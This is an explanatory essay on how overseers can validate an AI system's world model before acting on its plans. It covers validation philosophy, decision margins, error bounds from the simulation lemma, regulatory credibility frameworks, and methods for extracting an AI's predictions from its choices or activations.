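# Validating an AI's world model before trusting plans built on it

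## World models, plans and what validation can mean

A world model is whatever in an artificial intelligence (AI) system predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to actions. A planner is the part or process that compares courses of action by their predicted outcomes and picks one. Because the planner relies on these predictions, errors in the world model carry over into the plan. Before a high-stakes plan goes ahead, an overseer, which may be a person or a body, has to decide whether the predictions behind it are good enough to act on.

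The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out alternatives there before acting, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025). The term later got its technical meaning from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. An agent's action changes the state of the world, and the agent then observes only part of that state. A world model predicts how this loop will continue.

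The term "world model" has since come to be used loosely. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs, a company that builds such systems, objects that the same name is used for a video generator that produces beautiful but impossible flames and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. It also describes a generated city that looks flawless from a drone but falls apart when anyone tries to drive through it. An overseer who has seen only the drone footage knows very little about how the model behaves at street level.

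### Three forms of world model

In some systems the world model is a separate program. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, adapted a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind into a simulator that generates what a car's cameras and laser sensors would register on a given drive. Its engineers can enter different driving inputs from the ones the car actually used, for example to test whether it could safely have kept going where it yielded. This kind of simulator is the easiest for an overseer to check, because it can be run on its own, as often as needed, with any actions of interest.

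In robots and game-playing agents, the world model is usually inside the agent and works on a compressed description of the scene. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a predictor built at Meta with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One network condenses camera images into long lists of numbers called features. The predictor then uses recent features and the robot's next movement to compute the features of the next frame. Seeing that prediction as an image requires training another network to draw it.

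The knowledge implicit in a language model is harder to locate because nobody wrote it down as a separate program. If a model is asked to plan the move of a hospital's records to a new computer system, the order of the steps in its draft will make sense only given certain expectations about what each step does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a system trained to predict the next word may also learn representations of situations and of the outcomes of actions, and that further training on records of actions and their results improves its predictions. A language model can also predict outcomes explicitly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a "language world model" as a text generator that receives the history of a session and the agent's latest action, such as a web search, and produces what the environment would return.

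*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is still contested whether ordinary language models contain a world model in any strong sense. Quanta Magazine described an experiment in which a language model gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets. It seemed to have learned a patchwork of local rules rather than a consistent map. The dispute has limited importance for an overseer, because a plan depends on predictions whether they come from one coherent model or from thousands of rules of thumb. But incoherence does limit how much the overseer can infer from one good prediction about the next.

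### How a planner uses rollouts

A rollout is one simulated future. The world model produces it step by step, using each prediction as input for the next. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) usefully reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence of events that really happened.

Take a robot arm that has to put a block in a bowl. In the scheme that Zholus and colleagues use, an operator supplies a photograph of the finished state, and the system converts it into goal features *g*. The planner generates many candidate sequences of movements. For each sequence *a*, the world model produces a rollout that ends in predicted features *z(a)*, and the planner looks for the sequence whose rollout ends nearest the goal:

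a* = arg min ‖z(a) − g‖₁

The bars stand for a distance, here the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. Suppose there are three candidates. One grasps the block, carries it and releases it over the bowl, and its rollout ends at a distance of 0.2. Another closes the gripper too early and ends at 0.9. The last grasps the block but opens the gripper halfway, and ends at 0.8. The planner picks the sequence with 0.2. (Real systems compare far more candidates and search in rounds: they sample sequences, keep the best few, and sample again close to those.)

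If a world model wrongly predicts that a block stays put in an open gripper, a sequence of actions that drops the block scores about as well as one that delivers it, and the planner cannot tell them apart. Zholus and colleagues observed what looks much like this failure. Robots that planned with their smaller models often opened the gripper by accident after grasping and dropped the object, while robots that planned with models of 2 billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed.

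A robot can recover from some mistakes of this kind. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which RoboJEPA builds on, describes the usual routine, in which the robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Each new observation corrects part of the accumulated error. A plan to flood a valley or release an engineered organism can't be corrected this way once it is carried out, so the rollout has to be right in advance, at least about the things that matter.

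Some agents do not compare rollouts when choosing an action. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the Dreamer family of agents, which reached human level on Atari games and later controlled a real robot, practises on rollouts during training. Such an agent can then act on what it has learned without running a new rollout, in which case the overseer has no list of rejected futures to inspect.

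### Verification, validation and calibration

People who build simulations have long distinguished verification, which checks that a model computes what its makers intended, from validation, which checks that it matches the world well enough for a stated use. Verifying a flood model should catch a misplaced decimal point but not a tributary missing from the design, which may still cause the model to fail validation.

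The ecologist Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, warns that verification is harder than it sounds, since some program errors appear only in rare circumstances. Learned world models are hard to verify for a different reason. Their developers write the training procedure, but the models learn their predictions from data, so there is hardly any statement of intended behaviour to check the predictions against, and testing them depends almost entirely on validation.

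Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Earth scientists and ecologists also use the word for adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits a data set. "Tuning" is a better name for that, and readers who confuse the two meanings will find the older literature on validation very strange.

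### The argument that validation is impossible

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is the best-known argument against the idea that models can be validated. The US government was considering storing nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and its Department of Energy defined validation as the determination that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues replied that nobody can determine this for a natural system.

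Their reason is that natural systems are open. The premises of a mathematical proof contain everything that bears on its conclusion, but outside mathematics an unlisted circumstance can always change the outcome. They give the example of an author who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but a visitor finds the author gone because of a death in the family. The author was sincere, but the promise did not cover every circumstance that could prevent it from being kept. Likewise, no model of an aquifer or a climate can include every circumstance that could make its predictions wrong.

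Validating a model is difficult for several reasons. The inputs are always incomplete. A groundwater model, for example, needs the properties of the rock in every cell, but the cells may be kilometres wide and the measurements come from much smaller samples. Drilling enough holes to close the gap might alter the rock. More than one model can also fit the same data, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The data then give no ground for choosing between the models, so people must choose by simplicity or taste. Finally, two wrong assumptions may offset each other and make a faulty model look correct, often with no way for anyone to notice.

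Even a perfect match with the data does not prove that a model is true. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. If someone plans to stay home and work on a paper if it rains, a visitor who finds them at home working on it cannot conclude that it is raining, because they may have stayed home for another reason.

Oreskes and colleagues allow that observations can confirm a model to a degree, which grows with the number and variety of observations that agree with it. But they describe a common procedure in which modellers tuned a model on half the data and "verified" it on the other half. The second half almost always showed a misfit, and the modellers then tuned the model again, so the data meant for testing were used for tuning too. Reviewers later compared the predictions of five finished models with what had happened,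 and none was accurate. Usually the modellers had either got the basic conception of the site wrong or not foreseen how conditions would change.

In 1994, Oreskes and colleagues added in passing that the same is probably true of many models in artificial intelligence. A learned world model of traffic or a power grid describes an open system in their sense.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Rykiel answered that validation never had to meet the standard used in this argument. Validating a model means showing that it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, which people can check. They must first specify the purpose, the criteria for success and the context, and they must validate the model again if the context changes. A model with the wrong mechanism may still predict well, and for some uses that is enough. Rykiel also pointed out that dictionaries treat "confirm", "verify" and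 "validate" as synonyms, so the proposed switch to "confirmation" would not resolve the disagreement.

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker developed the reply into a general view. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), she argues that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than try to confirm the model itself. They usually know from the outset that the model is false, because they simplified it deliberately. If they treat one success as a reason to trust the model in general, they may also trust results that the success doesn't support.

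Parker defines adequacy in two senses. A model is adequate in an *instance* of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a *context* of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example of the second is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use, following their usual method, to predict whether the sea will exceed hazardous levels at given places within 48 hours. The claim that the model is adequate includes the user, the method and the circumstances. The same equations may fail with poorer data about the approaching storm.

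Climate scientists already work this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) discusses their decision to give less weight to, or exclude, some models from the recent CMIP6 generation when estimating future warming, but not some other quantities.

The reply refutes the claim that validation is impossible, provided that "validation" always means validation for a particular purpose. Much of the rest of the 1994 argument still holds. Incomplete inputs and the logical gap between matching data and proving a model correct no longer rule out validation, because adequacy does not require certainty, but they remain sources of error that someone has to estimate.

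Underdetermination, where more than one model fits the available records, is a more serious problem. It does little harm when people can test the models repeatedly in their intended use. If two storm-surge models both forecast reliably over many storms, the forecaster doesn't need to know which is truer. But a high-stakes plan usually involves an action nobody has taken, and two models that agree on every past record can disagree about what that action would do. Parker concedes that direct tests are then often impossible or undesirable. Testing a fallout model directly, for example, could mean waiting for a reactor breach. Evaluators can test the model on other materials in other places, but if the terrain there is simpler, success may support the model only weakly.

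A plan can also stop a model's errors from cancelling each other, and Parker accepts such errors only as long as they cancel systematically. For example, a traffic model might assume that 120 cars a minute arrive at a junction that can pass 100, when the true figures are 100 and 80. The model correctly predicts that the queue will grow by 20 cars a minute. If a plan closes half the lanes, the model predicts growth of 70 cars a minute, but the real queue grows by 60.

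Judging a model by its adequacy for a purpose leaves open who sets the standard. Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this problem in their notes, where they discuss a proposal that a model of the waste store need only be adequate for showing compliance with regulations. They object that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Neither Rykiel nor Parker resolves the problem, and it is worse when one party builds the model and another relies on it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that separating those who generate data from those who use them can prevent adequacy for purpose from being a good standard of evaluation. The overseer of an AI's plan is probably in a similar position, since the developer tested the system for its own purposes. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and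 Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that good prediction and justified confidence in safety are different goals, and that developers mostly design world models for the first.

One of Parker's answers to her critics is that when nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for precise prediction, it may still be adequate for an easier purpose, such as showing what could happen. A world model might therefore be good enough for rejecting a plan, by showing a possible disaster that nobody can rule out, but not nearly good enough for approving one.

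### Where the errors come from

A prediction can go wrong in its starting conditions, its parameters, its structure or its outside inputs. A navigation app that estimates an arrival time can make all four kinds of error. It may place the car on the motorway when the car is on the service road alongside, which is an error in the starting conditions. It may assume 50 miles an hour where traffic averages 40, a parameter error that makes the estimate 3 minutes too short over 10 miles and 30 minutes too short over 100. If its map leaves out lifting bridges, the error is structural, and no choice of speeds will make the app predict the wait at a raised bridge. And the weather forecast it uses, an outside input, may miss a snowstorm.

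Dietze (2017), in *Prediction in ecology*, puts most of this into one formula. Let *Y* be the quantity to predict, *X* the outside inputs, *θ* the parameters, *f* the model that turns them into the next value of *Y*, and *ε* whatever the model leaves unexplained at each step. If the errors are independent and not too large, and the parameters do not vary from place to place, the uncertainty (variance) of the next value is roughly

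Var[Yₜ₊₁] ≈ (∂f/∂Y)² Var[Yₜ] + (∂f/∂X)² Var[X] + (∂f/∂θ)² Var[θ] + Var[ε]

Each of the first three terms multiplies an uncertainty by the square of the model's sensitivity to it, so a badly known input adds little error if the prediction hardly depends on it. The starting conditions differ from the rest because each step starts from the result of the one before. If ∂f/∂Y is 2, a small initial error doubles at every step and is about a thousand times larger after ten, but if it is one half, the error fades. The atmosphere is unstable, so weather services put a lot of effort into measuring its present state.

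The formula has no term for errors of structure, so they need separate tests. It takes *f* as given, and the leftover *ε* accounts for a missing process only to the extent that the effects of that process look like random noise. In a neural network, the boundary between parameters and structure is also blurred, because whether the network represents lifting bridges at all depends on the values of its billions of parameters.

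An overseer judging a single plan can start with the plan itself, because it determines which predictions matter and how wrong they can be before another choice would have been better. The overseer then has to extract the AI's predictions in a form that can be compared with events, and test them on outcomes the model has not seen, under conditions unlike its training data, and on the effects of actions. Tests cannot cover everything, so the overseer also has to allow for errors in the model's structure, decide how much weight to give agreement among several models, and account for the tendency of any search for the best plan to select plans the model overrates. A mathematical guarantee may limit part of the remaining risk, under assumptions that themselves need checking. Finally, the overseer decides whether to accept the plan, usually before validation is complete.

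## Deciding how accurate the model has to be for a given plan

Some plans need a very accurate world model and others need hardly any accuracy. To find out how much a plan needs, an overseer can start by writing down the plan, the reference plan (what people would do otherwise), the time span and the outcomes that matter. The overseer can then work out the decision margin, which is the plan's predicted advantage over the reference plan or over the next best plan, whichever advantage is smaller.

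### Working back from the decision

Suppose an AI advises the operator of a reservoir. A storm is coming, and the AI proposes releasing a fifth of the water before it arrives. The reference plan is the usual schedule, which keeps the reservoir nearly full for the summer. If the storm then makes it overflow, the flood will do £100 million of damage to the town below. An early release prevents this, but the lost water will cost £10 million in the dry season, however bad the storm turns out.

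In the AI's world model, the chance of an overflow under the usual schedule is 12%. The expected loss is then £12 million under the reference plan and £10 million under the AI's plan, so the decision margin is £2 million.

The operator can now work out how accurate each prediction has to be, assuming the others are right. For the early release to be the better choice, the chance of an overflow has to be above 10%, the flood damage above about £83 million, and the cost of the lost water below £12 million. These limits may not hold if more than one prediction is wrong. If the true chance is 11% and the true damage is £90 million, both are within their limits, but the expected flood loss is only £9.9 million. That is less than the cost of the lost water, so the early release is the worse choice.

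The other entries on the list also affect the margin. If the operator counts only costs up to a week after the storm, the cost of the lost water is left out and the margin appears to be £12 million. If a smaller release would prevent the same flood for £5 million, the AI's plan is £5 million worse than that alternative, however much better it is than the usual schedule. Some outcomes shouldn't be given a monetary value. For example, the early release might endanger people camping by the river, and the operator may want a separate limit on that risk. The model would then have to predict the water level at the campsite, which the first calculation didn't need.

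### Why overall accuracy is the wrong target

The world model with the best average score can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose one model predicts wind, temperature, water quality and electricity demand almost perfectly, but puts the chance of an overflow at 12% when it is really 9%. Another model is poor at most of these things and gets the water temperature wrong by ten degrees, but it puts the chance of an overflow at 9%. The first model would do better on almost any general test of accuracy, yet it would lead the operator to spend £10 million to avoid an expected loss of £9 million. When the options are closer in value, a smaller error can reverse the choice. If the true chance were 9.9% and the model put it at 10.1%, an error of a fifth of a percentage point would be enough.

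The same error can be harmless when the margin is wide. If a flood would do £500 million of damage and the chance of an overflow is 12%, the early release is better by an expected £50 million, and it remains the better plan as long as the true chance is above 2%. Errors that change the estimated costs of both plans equally don't matter either. If the storm will wash away a road whatever the operator does, misjudging the repair bill doesn't affect which plan is better.

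Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, use small artificial worlds to prove that how accurate a model must be depends on the choice it is used for. For any error in the model's probabilities, however small, they construct a world where that error reverses the ranking of two actions. In another world, which has two variables, the model always gets one variable wrong but still computes the value of every possible plan exactly, because no reward depends on that variable. In a further example, three actions succeed about 25%, 25% and 75% of the time. A slightly inaccurate model is good enough for choosing between the first and the last, but may pick the worse of the first two. So an overseer who has approved a model for one comparison can't assume it is accurate enough for another, even within the same task.

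Choosing the worse of two nearly equal plans does little harm by itself. If the true risk is 9%, the operator who releases water loses £1 million on average compared with the better choice, a shortfall that decision theorists call regret. Small errors are more dangerous when they grow into large errors about what a plan is worth, which can easily happen in a plan with many steps.

### How one-step errors add up

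The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, describes this growth. It requires a measure of the error in a single predicted step, usually total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the model's probability for any one event and the true probability. If the model gives a 70% chance that the reservoir's level will fall tomorrow and a 30% chance that it will not, and the true chances are 69% and 31%, the distance is 0.01.

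Now suppose the operator has to manage the reservoir day by day for *H* days. Each day's reward is the share of the town's water demand that the reservoir meets, so it lies between 0 and 1. The value of a plan is the expected total reward, which lies between 0 and *H*. Assume the model has the starting state and the rewards right, and that its predicted distribution for the next day's state is within *e* of the true one in total variation, for every state and action.

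Start with the value that the model computes, and replace its predicted steps with the true ones, one at a time. After the first step, *H* − 1 rewards are still to come, so the best possible future is worth at most *H* − 1 more than the worst. Correcting the first step moves at most *e* of probability from some futures to others, and so changes the value of the plan by at most (*H* − 1)*e*. Correcting the second step changes it by at most (*H* − 2)*e*, because one reward fewer is at stake. This goes on until the last step, which can change the value by at most *e*. By then every step is true, so the total change is the model's error about the plan:

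error in value ≤ (H − 1)e + (H − 2)e + … + e = H(H − 1)e/2

With *e* = 0.01, the value of a 10-day plan can be wrong by up to 0.45 out of 10. The value of a 100-day plan can be wrong by up to 49.5 out of 100, nearly half of everything there is to gain. The plan is ten times longer and the possible error is 110 times larger. Beyond about 200 days the bound exceeds the highest possible value, and the overseer learns nothing from it. (If the predicted rewards can also be wrong, by up to 0.01 a day, this adds only 0.1 over 10 days and 1 over 100.)

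When an overseer compares two plans, the model may overrate one and underrate the other, so the possible error in the margin is twice as large. To be sure of the ranking on this basis alone, the overseer needs a margin *m* greater than *H*(*H* − 1)*e*. Turned round, this gives the accuracy that a plan requires:

e < m / (H(H − 1))

For a 10-day plan with a margin of 1, the model's error must never exceed about 0.011 per step. For a 100-day plan with a margin of 10, which is the same share of the total, the limit drops to about 0.001. Later proposals to certify plans rely on bounds of this kind.

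Smaller margins also take more real trials to check. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number needed to tell a beneficial change of plan from a harmful one grows with the inverse square of the true margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as many. Their simulations gave an exponent of 2.014, close to the predicted 2.

The bound is a worst case, but Zhu and colleagues describe a chain of events that comes close to it. In the reservoir version of their example, the real reservoir meets the town's full demand every day after the first, while the modeled reservoir has a 1% chance each night of failing permanently.

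| Length of plan (e = 0.01) | Highest possible value | Bound on the error for one plan | Error in the reservoir chain | Bound on the error in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| 50 steps | 50 | 12.25 | 10.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 | 99 |

The chain falls short of the bound in long plans because the reservoir can fail only once.

In practice the error is usually smaller than the bound. Some mistakes push the value up and others push it down, so they partly cancel. The effects of many mistakes also fade. A wrong prediction of Tuesday's water level hardly matters if rain refills the reservoir on Friday, whereas the bound allows for one wrong step wiping out all the remaining reward. Zhu and colleagues give a sharper version that replaces the number of remaining rewards with the gap the model computes between the best and worst futures from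 the next day's possible states. If that gap is never more than 2, the bound for the 100-day plan drops from 49.5 to just under 2. Their version also averages the errors over the situations the plan actually leads to, so a mistake about a state that never comes up doesn't increase the bound.

Total variation distance can exaggerate errors too, because it doesn't measure how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a model predicts a water level of exactly 20.0 metres and the true level will be 20.1, the distance is 1, the maximum. Zhu and colleagues offer a bound that does use how far the prediction is from the truth, but it holds only if a small change in the state never causes a large change in value. That condition can fail at the top of a dam, where ten centimetres can be the difference between a full reservoir and a flood.

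Estimating *e* is harder, because it has to cover every situation the plan might lead to, whereas a test measures the average error in the situations tested. Few overseers will ever have a reliable figure for *e*, except in small, well-understood systems. The formula is probably more useful for showing which plans require too much accuracy from a model. These are long plans with little margin for error, in which one bad step is hard to undo.

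### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Regulators of medical products rarely have such a figure either, so they use a process for deciding how much evidence a model needs. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for computer models of medical devices. As *In silico trials* describes the process, a developer first states a question of interest about the device's safety or performance. The developer then defines the context of use, which is the model's role in answering the question, and assesses the model risk. That risk determines the credibility goals the tests must meet.

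Model risk combines the model's influence on a decision, relative to other evidence, with the consequence of a wrong decision. *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* illustrates how these two factors differ. Developers may replace laboratory tests with a simulation when they ask whether blood flows through an artificial heart valve well enough, but combine the simulation with experiments when they ask whether the valve will cause clots or damage blood cells. The experiments reduce the simulation's influence on the decision but don't change the consequence of getting it wrong.

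The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapted these ideas to AI in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance for companies that use AI models to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The FDA illustrates the first three of its seven steps with an invented Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company testing the drug now wants an AI model to pick out the participants who can safely go home.

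The question of interest (step 1) is which participants are at low enough risk to go without hospital monitoring. In the context of use (step 2), the model predicts each participant's risk from their characteristics and laboratory results, and the decision rests on that prediction alone. The model's influence is therefore high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment. Together, these make the model risk (step 3) high.

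The FDA contrasts this with Drug B, where an AI system uses images to check whether vials contain the right volume. A wrong volume also has serious consequences, but staff independently measure a sample from every batch. That lowers the model's influence, so the model risk is medium.

The FDA's examples stop there, but in step 4 the company developing Drug A would plan its tests. It would have to describe the model and its training data, and test the model on independent data, perhaps from a different clinical trial. It should also set stricter pass marks than for a low-risk model. Overall accuracy would again be a poor measure. If 2 participants in 100 have the reaction, a model that sends everybody home is right 98% of the time, so the company needs to know what share of the participants who have the reaction the model would catch. The company would then carry out the plan (step 5), report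 the results and any departures from the plan (step 6), and decide with the FDA whether the model is adequate for this use (step 7).

If the model falls short, the company could reduce its influence, for example by adding a blood test a few hours after the dose. It could also test the model more rigorously, add training data, add safeguards such as a wearable alarm, or try a different kind of model. If none of these works, it has to narrow the proposed use or give it up. The reservoir operator has much the same choices, and the cheapest is probably to get a second storm forecast from a weather service. This reduces the influence of the AI's model only if the second forecast is independent of it.

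The guidance is not binding. In late June 2026, the FDA still marked it as a draft, "not for implementation". A month later, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the pace of the agency's AI strategy was uncertain because its commissioner and chief AI officer had left, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority.

A risk rating determines how rigorously to test a model, but not how much error to accept. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* notes that V&V 40 guides how rigorous the tests should be, but does not give instructions for doing them. According to *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, deciding that a model is valid enough is often subjective, even with careful measurements. That study proposes a more objective rule for a simulation of blood flowing through a nozzle, which is used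 to judge whether the forces in the fluid would damage red blood cells. Under this rule, engineers compare the simulation's error with the distance between the predicted force and the force that damages cells. This distance is the decision margin, measured here from a threshold of harm instead of a reference plan. If the predicted force is 100 units, an error of 50 is tolerable when damage starts at 400, but not when it starts at 120.

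### When an AI proposes plans of many kinds

Both frameworks assume that someone can state the question and the context of use before testing starts. This suits a model that sorts the participants of one trial. But an AI might propose a reservoir release on Monday, a new maintenance schedule on Tuesday and an evacuation route on Wednesday. Each proposal raises a new question with its own reference plan and margin, and the old test results may have little bearing on it. V&V 40 also has its roots in engineering, and ICCVAM's *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* (2024) points out that it implicitly assumes validation against well-controlled bench tests planned in advance. No such test exists for an evacuation.

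The FDA faces this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarises a discussion paper the agency published in August 2026. Regulators have traditionally had software tested on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but the range of both may now be too large for that to be practical. The FDA suggests an alternative modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, with benchmark tests of the finished device followed by confirmation in clinical use. It also suggests rating risk both by the severity of the consequences, as before, and on a scale from devices that only provide information to devices that act on their own. An AI whose plans go ahead without review would be at the far end of that second scale. These suggestions are tentative, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains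 that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA seeks comment on 26 questions, some of them about AI agents.

Examiners don't need to test a doctor on every possible patient, because they know from long experience how people who pass medical exams go on to perform. Testing an AI the same way is attractive, but examiners have no comparable experience with AI systems, whose competence can be patchy in unfamiliar ways. For example, the language model that could not cope with a few blocked streets in Manhattan would have passed a driving examiner's oral test.

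A more modest approach is to approve classes of plans. The reservoir operator could assess the AI's model for winter releases of up to a fifth of the water, with at least three days' warning of a storm, and for the smallest margin the operator is prepared to act on. Approving this class is, in Parker's terms, a claim that the model is adequate in a context of use, and each storm adds evidence for or against that claim. Any plan outside the class needs its own assessment. The approach works less well for the highest-stakes plans, because they are often the only ones of their kind.

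If the AI produces plans faster than people can assess them, the overseer may want the AI to fill in the worksheet as well. The AI can reasonably do the arithmetic and perhaps list the predictions. But people should choose the reference plan, the time span and the outcomes that count before they see the AI's margin, because a weak reference plan or a time span that ends early can make almost any proposal look good.

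## Finding out what the AI predicts

The reservoir operator has worked out that the early release makes sense only if the chance of an overflow is above 10%, and now has to find out what chance the AI assigns to one. If the world model is a separate simulator, the operator can simply run it a few thousand times under the usual schedule and count the overflows. For the many agents and language models that contain no separate simulator, an overseer can infer the predictions from the AI's choices, look for them inside the network, or ask the AI.

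### Inferring predictions from choices

An agent's choices can reveal what it predicts, much as people's bets reveal what they expect. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also prove that an outsider can reconstruct this model from the agent's choices alone.

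The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action, in a way that doesn't change over time. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose actions at random. It must also be competent enough that, for every goal of up to a given number of steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance any agent could have. With *δ* = 0.1, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

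Suppose a warehouse robot sometimes drops wet boxes, and the overseer wants to know how often it expects to drop them. The overseer sets a goal that the robot can reach in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then grip a wet box 100 times with at most *k* drops, or press a blue button and then grip a wet box 100 times with more than *k* drops. The robot's choice of button shows which result it treats as more likely, so it doesn't have to carry out the task. When *k* is 0, more than *k* drops are almost certain, so the robot presses blue. The overseer raises *k* one step at a time until the robot switches to red. If wet boxes slip 30% of the time, a perfect agent switches at 30, because that is the smallest *k* for which *k* or fewer drops are more likely than more than *k*. The overseer then divides 30 by 100 to get an estimate of 30%.

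With *N* grips, true probability *P* and estimate *P̂*, the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) )

For the robot, with *N* = 100 and *δ* = 0.1, the error bound is 0.048. Even with *δ* = 0.5 it is only 0.065, so we can still learn a lot about what a fairly unreliable agent predicts. Greater precision requires much longer goals, though. A task with *N* grips counts as a goal of 2*N* + 1 steps, and getting the error down to 0.01 takes about 2,300 grips, so the agent would have to be competent at goals of about 4,700 steps.

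Finding one probability takes up to 100 questions if the overseer raises *k* by one each time, or about 7 if each question halves the remaining range. A complete model needs a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations, which would take about 14,000 questions with the halving method. A system that takes 30 yes-or-no facts to describe has over a billion states, and nobody could work through all the combinations, so an overseer would have to limit the questions to the steps that the plan depends on.

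The method is weakest on rare events. If a spillway gate jams once in 1,000 attempts, a perfect agent facing 100 attempts presses red at once, because the most likely result is no jams, and the method estimates the probability of a jam as zero. The bound allows an error of 0.003 here, which is small but three times the true probability. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not have learned its world's unlikely transitions. This is a problem for an overseer because high-stakes plans often depend on those transitions.

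An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure on an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents that had learned from 10,000 random steps, the extracted model's probabilities were off by an average of 0.066 when the goals were short and 0.031 when they were long. For agents that had learned from only 500 steps, longer goals hardly helped, and the error stayed near 0.16. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's competence condition, but the procedure still worked well on average.

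The competence condition is awkward for an overseer, because anyone who already knew that an agent would succeed at almost every long task would hardly need to validate its world model. Richens and colleagues show that the overseer can instead assume that the agent's choices are close to the best ones according to *its own* world model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. This is more useful, because the overseer wants to know what the AI predicts before testing whether those predictions are true.

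The agent must still seriously pursue contrived goals about buttons and boxes. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that if all of an agent's goals end with the next step, even perfect choices put no limits on what the probabilities could be.

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. If the robot randomises, the overseer looks at which button it is more likely to press, and *δ* has to be below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a coin every time would still have at least half the best chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. In the example with 100 grips and *δ* = 0.1, the bound grows from 0.048 to 0.074.

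Cifuentes also finds simpler questions for agents that don't randomise. The overseer can offer the robot a choice between dropping the box on the first grip and managing several clean grips in a row. If the chance of a drop is 30%, a perfect agent prefers three clean grips (34%) to a drop, but prefers a drop to four clean grips (24%). From these two answers, the overseer can infer that the probability of a drop is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

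The extension to partly observed worlds is limited because its goals still refer to the true state of the world. The robot has to be good at keeping drops below 30 even if it can't see whether a box has fallen. Cifuentes notes that an agent can then achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent may not need to know the true probabilities, and nobody can recover them from its choices.

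### Looking inside the network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while it processes an input. To find out what they represent, researchers often train a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the situation from them. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was never given the board itself, but probes could predict from its activations which discs were where. Many people took this as evidence that networks trained only to predict sequences learn world models, though later experiments have made that conclusion less secure.

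In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between the pick-up and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The directions gave only the start, the destination and the compass direction of each turn. One network was trained on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the distances to imitate traffic, and a third on routes that wandered at random.

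| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds current intersection | Treats the same place alike | Tells different places apart | Valid routes without detours | With 1% detours | With 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | ~100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | ~100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

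All three networks did very well by the usual standards. They nearly always proposed a legal turn, and probes usually found the right intersection. The researchers then tested for coherence. Two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same onward turns, but the network trained on shortest routes treated such pairs alike only 10% of the time. It also recognised only 20% of the onward routes possible from one place but not from another.

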